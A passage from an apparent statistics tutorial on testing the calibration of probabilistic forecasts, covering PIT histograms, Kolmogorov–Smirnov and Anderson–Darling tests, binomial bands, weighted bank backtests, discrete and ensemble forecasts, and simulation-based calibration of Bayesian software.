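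The count at 97.5% is nearly useless here because the two distributions almost agree at that point. The 97.5% quantile is 1.96 for the normal distribution and 1.99 for the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The difference is much larger at 99%, where the quantiles are 2.33 and 2.61.

With 1,000 days, counting at four levels clearly outperforms both single counts in these two-sided tests. With 250 days, the period in the Basel rule, it does no better than the single count at 99%. The gap also narrows if the single count is one-sided. With 1,000 days, a one-sided count at 99% detects the three faults 43%, 31% and 75% of the time, and it detects the mildest fault slightly more often than counting at four levels does.

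The expected counts in the tail bins are so small (1.6 each for four levels and 250 days) that the chi-squared approximation is poor. At 250 days, Pearson's test rejected correct forecasts 8.5% of the time with eight levels and 21.5% with 64. The table's results for several levels therefore use a correction by Nass (1959), which rescales χ² and changes the degrees of freedom so that the mean and variance match those of a chi-squared distribution. The correction kept the false alarm rate close to 5%. Kratz and colleagues recommend the corrected test with four or eight levels.

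Using more levels doesn't help detect every fault. In another simulation, volatility changed from day to day and the losses had heavy tails. Over 1,000 days, a forecaster who modelled the volatility correctly but assumed normal tails failed the test 11% of the time with one count at 97.5% and 49% of the time with four levels. For a forecaster who assumed the right kind of tails but modelled the volatility poorly, the figures were 34% and 31%.

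Kratz and colleagues also tested forecasts of daily losses on the S&P 500 share index. From 2008 to 2011, losses exceeded one model's 99% quantile on 15 of 1,009 days, when 10 were expected, and a test of that single count did not reject the model. The test with eight levels did, largely because 14 losses fell in the second of its eight tail bins, where about three were expected. In all, 48 losses exceeded the 97.5% quantile, when 25 were expected, so a single count at that level would also have rejected the model, although such a count was nearly useless in the simulations. With several levels, the checker doesn't have to guess in advance which quantile will be wrong.

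## Testing every quantile at once

A histogram requires a choice of bins, which the empirical CDF of the PIT values avoids. This curve, F̂(p), gives the share of PIT values at or below p for every p from 0 to 1. With n forecasts, nF̂(p) is the number of outcomes at or below their predicted p quantiles, so it is Binomial(n, p) if the forecasts are right and the PIT values are independent. F̂ therefore provides the count needed for the one-quantile test at every p. If the forecasts are right, the curve stays close to the diagonal F̂(p) = p.

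Adding up the ten invented bars from left to right gives nine points on the curve for those 200 forecasts.

| Level p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 31 | 50 | 67 | 82 | 100 | 116 | 130 | 150 | 171 |
| Expected | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |

The counts are too high at low levels and too low at high levels, which is the pattern that narrow forecasts produce.

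### How counts at different levels are related

To test the whole curve, we need to know how its points vary together. Take two levels, s and t, with s below t. At each level, give a PIT value an entry of 1 if it is at or below that level and 0 otherwise. The product of its two entries is 1 only if the value is at or below s, since it is then also below t. The product therefore averages s, and the covariance of the two entries is s − st. Adding this up over n independent values gives n(s − st) for the counts, and dividing by n² gives the covariance of the shares. For two levels in either order, it is

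Cov(F̂(s), F̂(t)) = (min(s, t) − st) / n.

When s and t are the same level p, this is the binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n. For s below t, the correlation is √(s(1 − t) / (t(1 − s))), which is 0.95 between the 10% and 11% levels, 0.33 between 10% and 50%, and 0.11 between 10% and 90%. Counts at neighbouring levels are strongly correlated because they include nearly all the same outcomes. Out of 100 forecasts, the counts at 10% and 11% should differ by only about one outcome.

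A Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this overlap. If a checker tests the 10% and 11% quantiles at the 5% level each, Bonferroni allows for a combined false alarm rate of up to 10%. With a correlation of 0.95, the actual rate is only about 6.5%, because when one test rejects correct forecasts, the other usually does too. If the checker tests all 99 whole percentages, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.05% to reject at any one of them, so many bad forecasts pass.

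### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The best-known test of the whole curve dates from a 1933 paper by Andrei Kolmogorov. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal:

D = max over p of |F̂(p) − p|.

The curve is flat between PIT values, so the checker only has to measure the gap just before and just after each jump. For correct forecasts, the probability that D exceeds d is approximately 2e^(−2nd²). Setting this equal to α and solving for d gives the limit

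√(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

which is 0.136 for 100 forecasts at the 5% level. The test rejects if the curve strays more than 0.136 from the diagonal anywhere. Like the binomial limits, it doesn't depend on the shapes of the forecasts.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is stricter than Bonferroni-corrected counts at some quantiles and looser at others, although Valentin argues that it is strictly more powerful because it accounts for the covariance between levels. With 100 forecasts and 99 levels, Bonferroni allows a gap of about 0.174 at the median and 0.104 at the 10% quantile, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit is 0.136 at both. With only nine levels, from 10% to 90%, the Bonferroni limits fall to 0.139 and 0.083, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is barely stricter at the median and still looser in the tails.

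The test is weak in the tails because it uses the same limit at every quantile. The standard deviation of F̂(p) is 0.05 at the median but only 0.03 at the 10% quantile and 0.01 at the 1% quantile. The limit of 0.136 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations at the median and nearly 14 at the 1% quantile. As many as 14 outcomes out of 100 can fall below their 1% quantiles without a rejection, although correct forecasts would produce that many in only about two of every trillion records.

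In the invented record of 200 forecasts, the limit is 0.096. If the PIT values are evenly spread within each bin, the largest gap is about 0.057 and the p-value is about 0.5. The test therefore does not reject calibration, even though the 80% intervals missed 60 outcomes instead of the expected 40.

The Anderson–Darling test, as NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test* explains, gives more weight to the tails. It divides the squared gap at each level by p(1 − p), which is proportional to its binomial variance, and adds up the results over all levels:

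A² = n ∫ (F̂(p) − p)² / (p(1 − p)) dp.

If the forecasts are right, every level then contributes equally on average, and A² averages 1. The test rejects at the 5% level if A² is above about 2.49. In the invented record, A² is about 2.0 and the p-value is about 0.09, which is much lower than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value but still too high to reject. A single outcome that the forecaster called impossible, such as a population of 11 million for Botswana, makes A² infinite.

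### Bands with binomial limits

The Anderson–Darling test returns one number, which doesn't show where the forecasts went wrong. A band around the diagonal shows where, and it can be narrow in the tails if its width at each level follows the binomial distribution. The width is hard to choose because separate 95% limits at each level would cause too many false alarms, as they do for the bars of a histogram.

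Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, find the right width by simulation:

1. Choose the levels at which to evaluate the curve, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99.
2. Simulate a large number of lists, say 10,000, each containing n uniform random numbers. These represent the PIT values of correct forecasters.
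3. At each level, count the numbers in a list that are at or below it, and find the binomial probabilities of a count at least that low and of one at least that high. Take the smallest probability at any level and double it. This is the list's most extreme p-value.
4. Find the value γ that has 5% of these most extreme p-values below it.
5. At each level p, draw the limits at the γ/2 and 1 − γ/2 quantiles of Binomial(n, p), divided by n.

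A simulated curve leaves the band somewhere only if its smallest p-value is below γ, which happens for 5% of the lists. The band therefore contains the whole curve of a correct forecaster 95% of the time. The simulation accounts for the covariance between levels because each list supplies the counts at all levels together.

Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.3% for 100 forecasts. The table shows the counts that each method would allow.

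| Quantile | Expected count | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Binomial band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 to 14 | 0 to 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 to 23 | 2 to 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 37 to 63 | 35 to 65 |

The binomial band is slightly wider in the middle and much narrower in the tails.

Säilynoja and colleagues also found a way to calculate γ without simulation. If r of the n values lie at or below one level, z, the other n − r are spread uniformly between z and 1, so each lands at or below the next level, z′, with probability (z′ − z)/(1 − z). The number that do follows a binomial distribution that depends on r but not on the counts at earlier levels. A program can therefore go through the levels in order, tracking the probability of reaching each count without leaving the band, and adjust γ until these probabilities add up to 95% at the last level. For 250 values on a 2015 laptop, this took 0.6 seconds, while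 10,000 simulations took 10 seconds. Because counts are whole numbers, the band's coverage isn't exactly 95%, but it was within one percentage point for samples of 50 to 2,000.

They compared the band with other uniformity tests by distorting samples of 100 uniform values in three ways and measuring how often each test rejected uniformity. The band did about as well as the test recommended for each kind of distortion, except when the values were bunched in the middle, as happens when forecasts are too wide. Some other tests did better in that case.

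With many outcomes, the band becomes so narrow that it is hard to see on the plot. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, suggest plotting F̂(p) − p instead, which turns the diagonal into a horizontal line. Forecasts that are too high produce a hump above the line, forecasts that are too low produce a trough below it, and forecasts that are too narrow produce a curve that rises near both ends and falls in between. Unlike a histogram, this plot requires no choice of bins. In one example from the 2021 paper, a histogram of 250 values stayed within its limits with 20 bins but not with 50, while the curve for the same values stayed inside its band.

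### The k-th smallest PIT value

So far we have fixed a level and counted the PIT values below it. We can also fix a count, k, and ask where the k-th smallest PIT value lies. Call this value U₍ₖ₎. It is at or below p exactly when at least k of the PIT values are, so its CDF is a sum of binomial probabilities:

P(U₍ₖ₎ ≤ p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

To get the density, we differentiate with respect to p. The term for j gives two parts:

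C(n, j) j pʲ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ − C(n, j)(n − j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ⁻¹.

Since C(n, j)(n − j) = C(n, j + 1)(j + 1), the negative part of each term cancels the positive part of the next. The negative part of the last term is zero. Only the positive part of the first term remains:

k C(n, k) pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) density, so U₍ₖ₎ follows that distribution and has mean k/(n + 1).

The probability that 17 or more of 100 outcomes fall below their 10% quantiles therefore equals the probability that a Beta(17, 84) variable is at most 0.1, which is 0.0206. This relation also makes the Clopper–Pearson interval quick to calculate. For 17 out of 100, its lower end is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(17, 84) and its upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(18, 83).

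The beta distribution is especially useful for judging extreme PIT values. For 100 correct forecasts, the smallest PIT value follows Beta(1, 100) and lies between 0.00025 and 0.036 with probability 95%. A smallest value of 0.001 is therefore not unusual, but one of 0.05 suggests that the lower tails are too wide.

Aldor-Noiman, Brown and colleagues had already drawn simultaneous bands for plots of ordered data in *The Power to See* (2013). As Säilynoja and colleagues describe the method, it uses beta distributions to set horizontal limits for each ordered value, whereas the binomial bands set vertical limits for the curve. The two hardly differ in large samples, but the binomial version works better when the PIT values can take only a few distinct values.

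### Folded PIT values

For someone who checks prediction intervals, a PIT value of 0.05 and one of 0.95 mean much the same thing, because both outcomes lie at the edge of the 90% interval. The folded PIT value,

v = |2u − 1|,

treats them alike. It is 0 at the forecast median and 1 at either extreme, and it is 0.9 for both of these outcomes. In general, v is at or below λ exactly when u lies between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2, which means that the outcome is inside the central interval of level λ. The empirical CDF of the folded values at λ is therefore the observed coverage of the λ intervals. Since that range of u has length λ, the folded values are uniform if the original ones are, and the same tests apply.

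In the invented record, the central intervals have the following coverage.

| Stated level | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside, of 200 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 140 |
| Coverage | 17% | 31.5% | 50% | 70% |

The largest gap is now about 0.10, above the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit of 0.096, so the test rejects. Folding adds the excesses in the two tails together. Without it, the lower-tail excess lifts the curve above the diagonal, the upper-tail excess pulls it below, and the test uses only the larger gap.

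Folding also lets Valentin extend the one-sided check of coverage to every level at once. The test rejects the forecasts if coverage at any level falls short by more than

√(ln(1/α) / (2n)),

which is 0.122 for 100 forecasts and 0.087 for 200 at the 5% level.

### What folding does to a biased forecast

Valentin calls the one-sided folded test "effectively blind to bias", where bias means forecasting consistently too high or too low. Valentin argues that bias tilts the PIT histogram without pushing folded values towards 1. A forecaster with the right widths but the wrong centres would therefore pass, which Valentin considers desirable when only the widths matter for safety.

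This is correct if the tilt is a straight line. Suppose the density of the PIT values is 1 + c(2u − 1), which slopes upwards if c is positive. The values u = (1 + v)/2 and u = (1 − v)/2 both fold onto v, and the density of v is the average of the densities at these two points:

½[(1 + cv) + (1 − cv)] = 1.

The folded values are exactly uniform, so no test of them can detect the slope.

But bias in a normal forecast produces a curve, not a straight line. Suppose the forecast has the right standard deviation but its mean is off by b standard deviations. If x is the distance from the forecast mean, in standard deviations, the density of the folded values is

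e^(−b²/2) × (e^(bx) + e^(−bx)) / 2.

This is below 1 at the centre and grows without limit in the tails. The bias therefore pushes folded values towards 1, the direction in which the one-sided test rejects. With a bias of half a standard deviation, the 90% interval extends 2.145 true standard deviations on one side of the true mean and 1.145 on the other, and contains 86% of outcomes. The 80% interval contains 75% and the 50% interval 45%. An unbiased forecast with a standard deviation about 11% too small would have almost the same coverage.

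The largest shortfall in coverage is 0.058, for intervals at about the 70% level. With 100 outcomes, the limit is 0.122, so the one-sided test will usually miss the bias. With 1,000 outcomes, the limit falls to 0.039 and the test rejects about nine times out of ten. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the unfolded values rejects about as often with only 100 outcomes, because the bias produces a larger gap in those values, 0.197.

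For small biases, Valentin's description is nearly right. The gap in the unfolded curve is roughly proportional to the bias b, but the shortfall in coverage is roughly proportional to b². With a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation, the shortfall is at most 0.0024, and the limit would only become that small with about 250,000 outcomes.

A forecaster with a larger bias shouldn't pass a safety check anyway. When the bias is half a standard deviation, 12.6% of outcomes fall beyond one end of the 90% interval, instead of the 5% the forecaster predicted. If the cliff is on that side, the robot is in more danger than even the 86% coverage implies. A checker who knows which side is dangerous should count the outcomes beyond the quantile on that side and leave the PIT values unfolded.

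### Weighting exceedances by quantile

Binomial bands give every quantile the same protection. Gordy and McNeil let a bank regulator put more emphasis on large losses by giving each quantile level a weight. Each day's score, W, is the total weight of the quantiles that the loss reached or exceeded. If the levels are α₁, α₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then

W = Σ wᵢ × 1{PIT ≥ αᵢ},

where the last factor is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A correct forecast exceeds its αᵢ quantile with probability 1 − αᵢ, so W has mean Σ wᵢ(1 − αᵢ). Its variance follows from the covariance between levels:

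σ² = Σ Σ wᵢwⱼ (min(αᵢ, αⱼ) − αᵢαⱼ).

The test compares the average of W over n days with its expected value, μ:

Z = √n × (average W − μ) / σ.

If the forecasts are right and n is large, Z is approximately standard normal. If all the weight is on one level, the test based on Z is the normal approximation to the binomial test. Testing the exceedance counts at several levels jointly, instead of combining them into Z, gives Pearson's chi-squared test.

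Suppose a regulator gives a weight of 1 to each of the 98.5%, 99% and 99.5% quantiles and observes two banks for 250 days. W is then the number of these quantiles that a day's loss exceeds. If a bank's model is correct, W has a mean of 0.03 and a variance of 0.069, so its total over the 250 days has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 4.2. Both banks have losses above the 99% quantile on six days, but their counts for the other two quantiles differ.

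| | Above 98.5% | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Total | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| First bank | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 | 2.8 |
| Second bank | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1.6 |

A count at 99% can't separate the banks, but the weighted test rejects only the first, whose exceedances were mostly severe. (With so few exceedances, the normal approximation is rough.)

Gordy and McNeil tried different weights on PIT values that US banks had reported for ten trading portfolios between 2013 and 2015. For some portfolios, the test result depended on the weights. One portfolio had about half the expected number of PIT values between 0.95 and 0.985. A count at 99% gave a p-value of 0.10, while equal weights on all levels from 95% to 99.5% gave 0.015. In another portfolio, fairly large losses were too rare and very large ones too common. The count at 99% gave a p-value of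 0.018, but equal weights on the wider range gave 0.77 because the two faults cancelled out. A joint test of two sets of weights, one rising across the range and the other falling, gave 0.021.

Such results can tempt testers to try several sets of weights and report the most convenient one. Gordy and McNeil want the regulator's priorities to determine the weights, not "the blind pursuit of power". By design, their test does not check for faults at levels with no weight.

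Gordy and McNeil (2024), in *Spectral backtests unbounded and folded*, allow weights that grow without limit towards the extreme tail. With equal weights on all levels above 97.5%, a loss at the 99.75% quantile scores 0.9 and even the worst possible loss scores only 1. If the weight at level α is instead proportional to 1/(1 − α), the score is ln(0.025/(1 − PIT)), which is 2.3 at the 99.75% quantile and 4.6 at the 99.975% quantile. They simulated 500 days on which the forecaster assumed normal losses but the actual losses followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The test with equal weights detected the error 21% of the time and the test with growing weights 65%, while both rejected correct forecasts slightly less than 5% of the time. The drawback of emphasizing the extreme tail, as they warned in an earlier paper, is that one or two very large PIT values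 can decide the result.

Folding can add to the power of these tests. A model that underestimates large losses often underestimates large gains too, because it has missed a rise in volatility, but a test of the upper tail doesn't use the gains. In the same simulation, a joint test with two sets of weights detected the heavy tails 74% of the time when it used only the largest 2.5% of losses, and 92% when folding added the largest 2.5% of gains. But for skewed losses with otherwise nearly normal tails, folding reduced detection from 52% to 16%. The model predicted too few large losses and too many large gains, and folding averaged the two errors.

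## Discrete outcomes and forecasts made of samples

The tests so far require a forecast CDF that is continuous and that the checker can calculate exactly. Forecasts of counts have CDFs that rise in jumps, so they aren't continuous. Many weather forecasts consist of a few dozen simulated outcomes instead of a formula, so the checker can't calculate their CDFs exactly. Binomial counts still work in both cases, but they need adjustments.

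Suppose a forecaster expects an average of one burglary a month in a village and predicts each month's count with a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the usual choice for counts of rare, unrelated events. This distribution gives a count of k the probability e⁻¹/k!.

| Burglaries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.061 | 0.015 |
| CDF | 0.368 | 0.736 | 0.920 | 0.981 | 0.996 |

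The 10% quantile is the smallest count at which the CDF reaches 0.1, which is 0. If the forecast is right, an average of 37 outcomes in 100 are at or below this quantile, instead of 10, so a test against Binomial(100, 0.1) almost always rejects. Counting PIT values below 0.1 doesn't help, because the smallest possible PIT value is 0.368 and the count is always 0.

*Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) proves that, for a correct discrete forecast, the PIT value is at or below p with probability p only if the CDF takes the value p exactly. If every forecast were this same Poisson distribution, the checker could count the months without burglaries and compare the total with Binomial(n, 0.368). But forecasts usually differ, and their CDFs jump to different values, so no single p can be used for all of them.

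The problem shrinks as counts grow. For a Poisson forecast with mean 100, the 10% quantile is 87, and about 10.4% of outcomes are at or below it. *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015) therefore recommends the ordinary PIT for high counts and adjusted versions for low ones.

### Filling the jumps at random

The randomised PIT replaces F(y) with a random point on the jump that F makes at the outcome:

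Z = F(y−) + V × (F(y) − F(y−)).

Here F(y−) is the forecast probability of a value strictly below y, and V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independent of the forecast and the outcome. If one burglary occurs, F(y−) is 0.368 and F(y) is 0.736, so Z is uniformly distributed between them. With V = 0.25, Z is 0.46. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* credits versions of this idea to Smith (1985), Dunn and Smyth (1996) and Brockwell (2007).

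To prove that Z is uniform if the forecast is right, take any level p and let k be the count at which the CDF jumps past it, so that p lies between F(k − 1) and F(k). Z is at or below p in two cases. Either the outcome is below k, which has probability F(k − 1), or it equals k and the random point lands on the part of the jump below p. The probability of the latter is

(F(k) − F(k − 1)) × (p − F(k − 1)) / (F(k) − F(k − 1)) = p − F(k − 1).

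The two probabilities add up to p. At the 10% level, for example, 36.8% of the outcomes are 0, and 27.2% of those get a Z at or below 0.1, which is 10% of all outcomes. The number of Z values at or below 0.1 is therefore Binomial(n, 0.1) again.

*Empirical Validation of a New Data Product from the Interstellar Boundary Explorer* (2023), a study of satellite data, drew 100,000 counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 and plotted their PIT values with and without randomisation. Only the randomised values gave a flat histogram.

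The formula also covers forecasts that are partly discrete. A rainfall forecast might give a 60% probability to a dry day and spread the rest over positive amounts. A dry day then gets a random value between 0 and 0.6. A day with 5 mm of rain gets F(5) as usual, because F doesn't jump at 5 mm.

The drawback is that the result depends partly on the random numbers. Suppose that 45 of 100 Poisson forecasts with mean 1 have an outcome of 0. Each of these zeros gets a value at or below 0.1 with probability 0.272, so the number of such values averages 12.2, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across sets of random numbers. The two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the forecasts if this number is 17 or more, which happens for about 8% of the sets, so checkers with the same forecasts and outcomes can reach different conclusions. A checker should at least fix the seed of the random number generator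 in advance, to avoid the temptation to run the program again.

The noise also reduces power. If the true probability of a month without burglaries is 50%, then with 100 forecasts a direct count of such months detects the fault about 76% of the time, while the randomised count at the 10% level detects it about 20% of the time.

Averaging over many seeds removes the noise from randomisation, but the averages no longer have the uniform distribution that a binomial test needs, because every outcome of 1 under the same forecast ends up near the same point. Such averages can still help to compare ways of fitting a model. *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) used them for this purpose with the number of adverse events among 117 patients with Crohn's disease, converting each patient's values to the normal scale and averaging them over 100 seeds.

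### Spreading each outcome over its jump

Claudia Czado, Tilmann Gneiting and Leonhard Held proposed a version without random numbers in 2009. Instead of picking one point on the jump, the checker spreads the outcome evenly over it. An outcome k contributes the function

A(u) = 0 if u is at or below F(k − 1),

A(u) = (u − F(k − 1)) / (F(k) − F(k − 1)) if u is between F(k − 1) and F(k),

A(u) = 1 if u is at or above F(k).

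A(u) is the probability that a randomised PIT value for this outcome is at or below u. The average of these functions over all forecasts replaces the empirical CDF of the PIT values, and its increase across each bin gives the height of that bin's histogram bar. In a histogram with ten bins, an outcome of 1 under the burglary forecast adds 0.09 to the fourth bar, 0.27 to each of the next three and 0.10 to the eighth. *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) adapts the method to other discrete quantities, such as ratios of counts.

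This method always gives the same histogram for the same data, but the bars are no longer binomial counts. If all 100 forecasts are Poisson with mean 1, the first bar is 0.272 times the number of zeros. Its standard deviation is 1.3, whereas the binomial formula gives 3.0, so binomial limits would be more than twice as wide as they should be. The first three bars are also always equal, because every zero adds the same amount to each. To get correct limits, a checker can simulate an outcome from each forecast, build the histogram, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the bars vary when the forecasts are right.

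A formal test can also avoid random numbers. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) bases a test for ordered categories on a non-random transform and argues that this improves the test's power. The test also accounts for uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters.

The software package that Bosse and colleagues describe uses the non-random version by default. The manual's formula for the random version, in R Documentation's *pit_histogram_sample*, starts from F(k) instead of F(k − 1). Code written from this formula would give values between 0.736 and 1.104 for an outcome of 1.

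### Yang's double transform

For counts, F(y) isn't uniform even if the forecasts are right, but its correct distribution can be computed from the forecasts. Yang (2024), in *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, keeps F(y) as it is and uses this distribution to correct for the non-uniformity. Let H(s) be the probability, computed from the forecasts, that F(y) is at or below s. Applying H to F(y) is a second probability integral transform, so the result is uniform if the forecasts are right and F(y) varies continuously.

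For a single forecast, the probability that F(y) is at or below s is the highest value of its CDF that doesn't exceed s. H(s) is the average of these values over the forecasts. Suppose the forecast for one village is Poisson with mean 0.7 and no burglary occurs, so F(y) = 0.50. Three other villages have Poisson forecasts with means 0.5, 1 and 2. Their highest CDF values not above 0.50 are 0 for the first (whose CDF starts at 0.61), 0.37 for the second and 0.41 for the third. The average of these, 0.26, is the double PIT value. A real check would average over many more villages. Yang leaves out the forecast being checked because including it would cause bias.

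The method gives one value for each outcome without using random numbers, but it requires forecasts that vary continuously, for example with each village's population. If all the forecasts were the same, F(y) could take only a few values, and the second transform would not change them. On a scale with a top category, such as five-star ratings, every outcome in that category has F(y) = 1, so Yang calculates a different value for those outcomes. Yang also found that the double PIT has limited ability to detect a wrong model for the average outcome, and supplies a separate plot for detecting this problem. Yang and Lee's software, *assessor*, does these calculations.

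Resin and colleagues compared this property with probabilistic calibration, which for discrete outcomes means that the randomised PIT values are uniform. They proved in June 2026 that neither property implies the other. One of their examples has three possible outcomes (1, 2 and 3) and three forecasts, each issued a third of the time.

| Forecast for 1, 2 and 3 | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0%, 25%, 75% |
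| 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 25%, 75%, 0% |

F(y) equals 0.5 when the outcome is 1 after the top row's forecast or 2 after the bottom row's forecast. The forecasts imply that this happens in (50% + 25%)/3 = 25% of cases, and it does happen in (0% + 75%)/3 = 25% of cases. The errors cancel in the same way at every other value of F(y), so the double PIT does not detect that the top row's forecast gives a 50% probability to an outcome that never follows it. The randomised PIT detects the fault, because only 17% of its values are below 0.25.

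In another example, with six forecasts, the randomised PIT values are exactly uniform, but F(y) equals 0.4 in 15% of cases, although the forecasts imply 16.7%. For continuous forecasts and for yes-or-no outcomes, the randomised PIT values are uniform if and only if the distribution of F(y) matches the one the forecasts imply. For counts and ratings with more than two possible values, it makes sense to check both properties.

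### Forecasts made of draws

An ensemble is a forecast given as a finite set of simulated values, or members. Suppose it consists of L independent draws from a continuous predictive distribution F that the checker never sees. The checker can't calculate F(y) for the outcome y, but can count how many draws are below y. This count is the outcome's rank, from 0 to L.

If the outcome's PIT value is u, each draw falls below the outcome with probability u, so the rank is Binomial(L, u). The checker doesn't know u, but if F is right, u is uniform. The probability of rank r is therefore the average of the binomial probability over all u from 0 to 1:

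I(r) = ∫ C(L, r) uʳ (1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ du.

For r below L, we can integrate by parts, integrating uʳ and differentiating (1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ. The boundary term is zero because uʳ⁺¹(1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ is zero at both ends. This leaves

I(r) = C(L, r) × (L − r)/(r + 1) × ∫ uʳ⁺¹ (1 − u)ᴸ⁻ʳ⁻¹ du.

Since C(L, r) × (L − r)/(r + 1) = C(L, r + 1), the right-hand side is I(r + 1). All L + 1 ranks therefore have the same probability, 1/(L + 1).

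The result can also be shown without calculus. If F is right, the outcome is one more draw from the same distribution, so each of the L + 1 values is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on.

With nine draws, each rank from 0 to 9 has probability 10%. The outcome is below all nine draws 10% of the time and above all nine 10% of the time, so their range covers 80% of outcomes. Over n forecasts with fresh draws each time, the number of outcomes below all nine draws is Binomial(n, 0.1), the same as for an exact 10% quantile. With L draws, the number of outcomes with rank r or lower is Binomial(n, (r + 1)/(L + 1)).

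To use tests designed for continuous PIT values, the checker can add a uniform random number V to the rank and divide by L + 1. With nine draws, an outcome of rank 3 gets a value between 0.3 and 0.4.

### Coverage errors from small ensembles

Treating a ten-member ensemble as the whole forecast, with a 10% probability on each member and none elsewhere, makes its 80% interval too narrow. The empirical 10% quantile is the smallest member, and the empirical 90% quantile is the ninth smallest. The interval between them contains only the outcomes with ranks from 1 to 8, which is 8/11 of outcomes, or 73%.

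| Draws | Range covers | Empirical 80% interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 76.2% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 79.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 79.9% |

These errors arise even if every draw comes from exactly the right distribution. Over 1,000 forecasts with ten draws each, the supposed 80% intervals would contain about 727 outcomes. That is 5.8 standard deviations below the 800 expected under a binomial test with probability 0.8, so the forecaster would wrongly be judged overconfident. The checker should instead compare the count with Binomial(1,000, 8/11), or ask for a number of draws that fits the level, such as nine or 19 for an 80% interval. Levels far into the tail require large ensembles. Testing a 1% quantile this way takes 99 draws, and testing a range that covers 99% of outcomes takes 199.

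Resin and colleagues show that a forecast read literally as the empirical CDF of a random sample isn't probabilistically calibrated for a continuous outcome, even if the sample comes from the outcome's own distribution. Some software still calculates PIT values from this CDF. win-builder's *test pit* (2026), a test file for a statistical program, gives an outcome of 1 a random value between 0.5 and 1 when the two draws are 0 and 1. The outcome ties with the upper draw, so the ranking method would be equally likely to place it in either of the two positions above the lower draw. Its value would then lie between 1/3 and 1, though the difference between the methods hardly matters with thousands of draws.

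### Rank histograms in weather forecasting

Weather centres produce ensembles by running a numerical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. To check an ensemble, meteorologists rank each observation among its members and draw a histogram with one bar for each rank. The shapes mean the same as in PIT histograms, so a U shape suggests that the members are too close together. Thomas Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), a well-known guide to these plots, shows that biased forecasts can still produce a flat histogram.

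If an observation is statistically indistinguishable from the members of a weather ensemble, it is equally likely to take any place among them, so the ranks are uniform even if the members aren't strictly independent draws. Measurement errors can make the ranks uneven. If the members predict the true temperature but the thermometer is off by up to a degree, readings will fall outside the ensemble too often unless the checker adds similar errors to the members.

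Ties also distort the rank histogram. Suppose an ensemble of nine members correctly gives a 70% probability to a dry day. Rainfall cannot be negative, so on a dry day no member is below the observation, and the observation gets rank 0. At least 70% of the observations therefore get rank 0, instead of the expected 10%, and the histogram has a large spike on the left.

The remedy is the same as for jumps in a CDF. If b members are below the observation and t are equal to it, the checker picks the rank at random from the integers b to b + t. On a dry day with six dry members, the rank is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6. This is equivalent to putting the tied values in random order, which restores the uniform distribution.

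### Testing Bayesian software

The rank argument can also help find errors in statistical software. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes what is known about a parameter before the data are observed, and a model of how the data depend on the parameter. It produces a posterior distribution for the parameter given the data, usually as a set of draws. For complicated models nobody knows the exact posterior, so a programming error can easily go unnoticed.

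Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed the following test:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Give the data to the software and obtain L posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the value from step 1.
5. Repeat all this many times and check whether the ranks are uniform.

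The posterior is the forecast, and the value from step 1 is the outcome. The prior and the model generated both the value and the data, so the value follows the exact posterior given the data. If the software works, its draws follow the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to L has probability 1/(L + 1).

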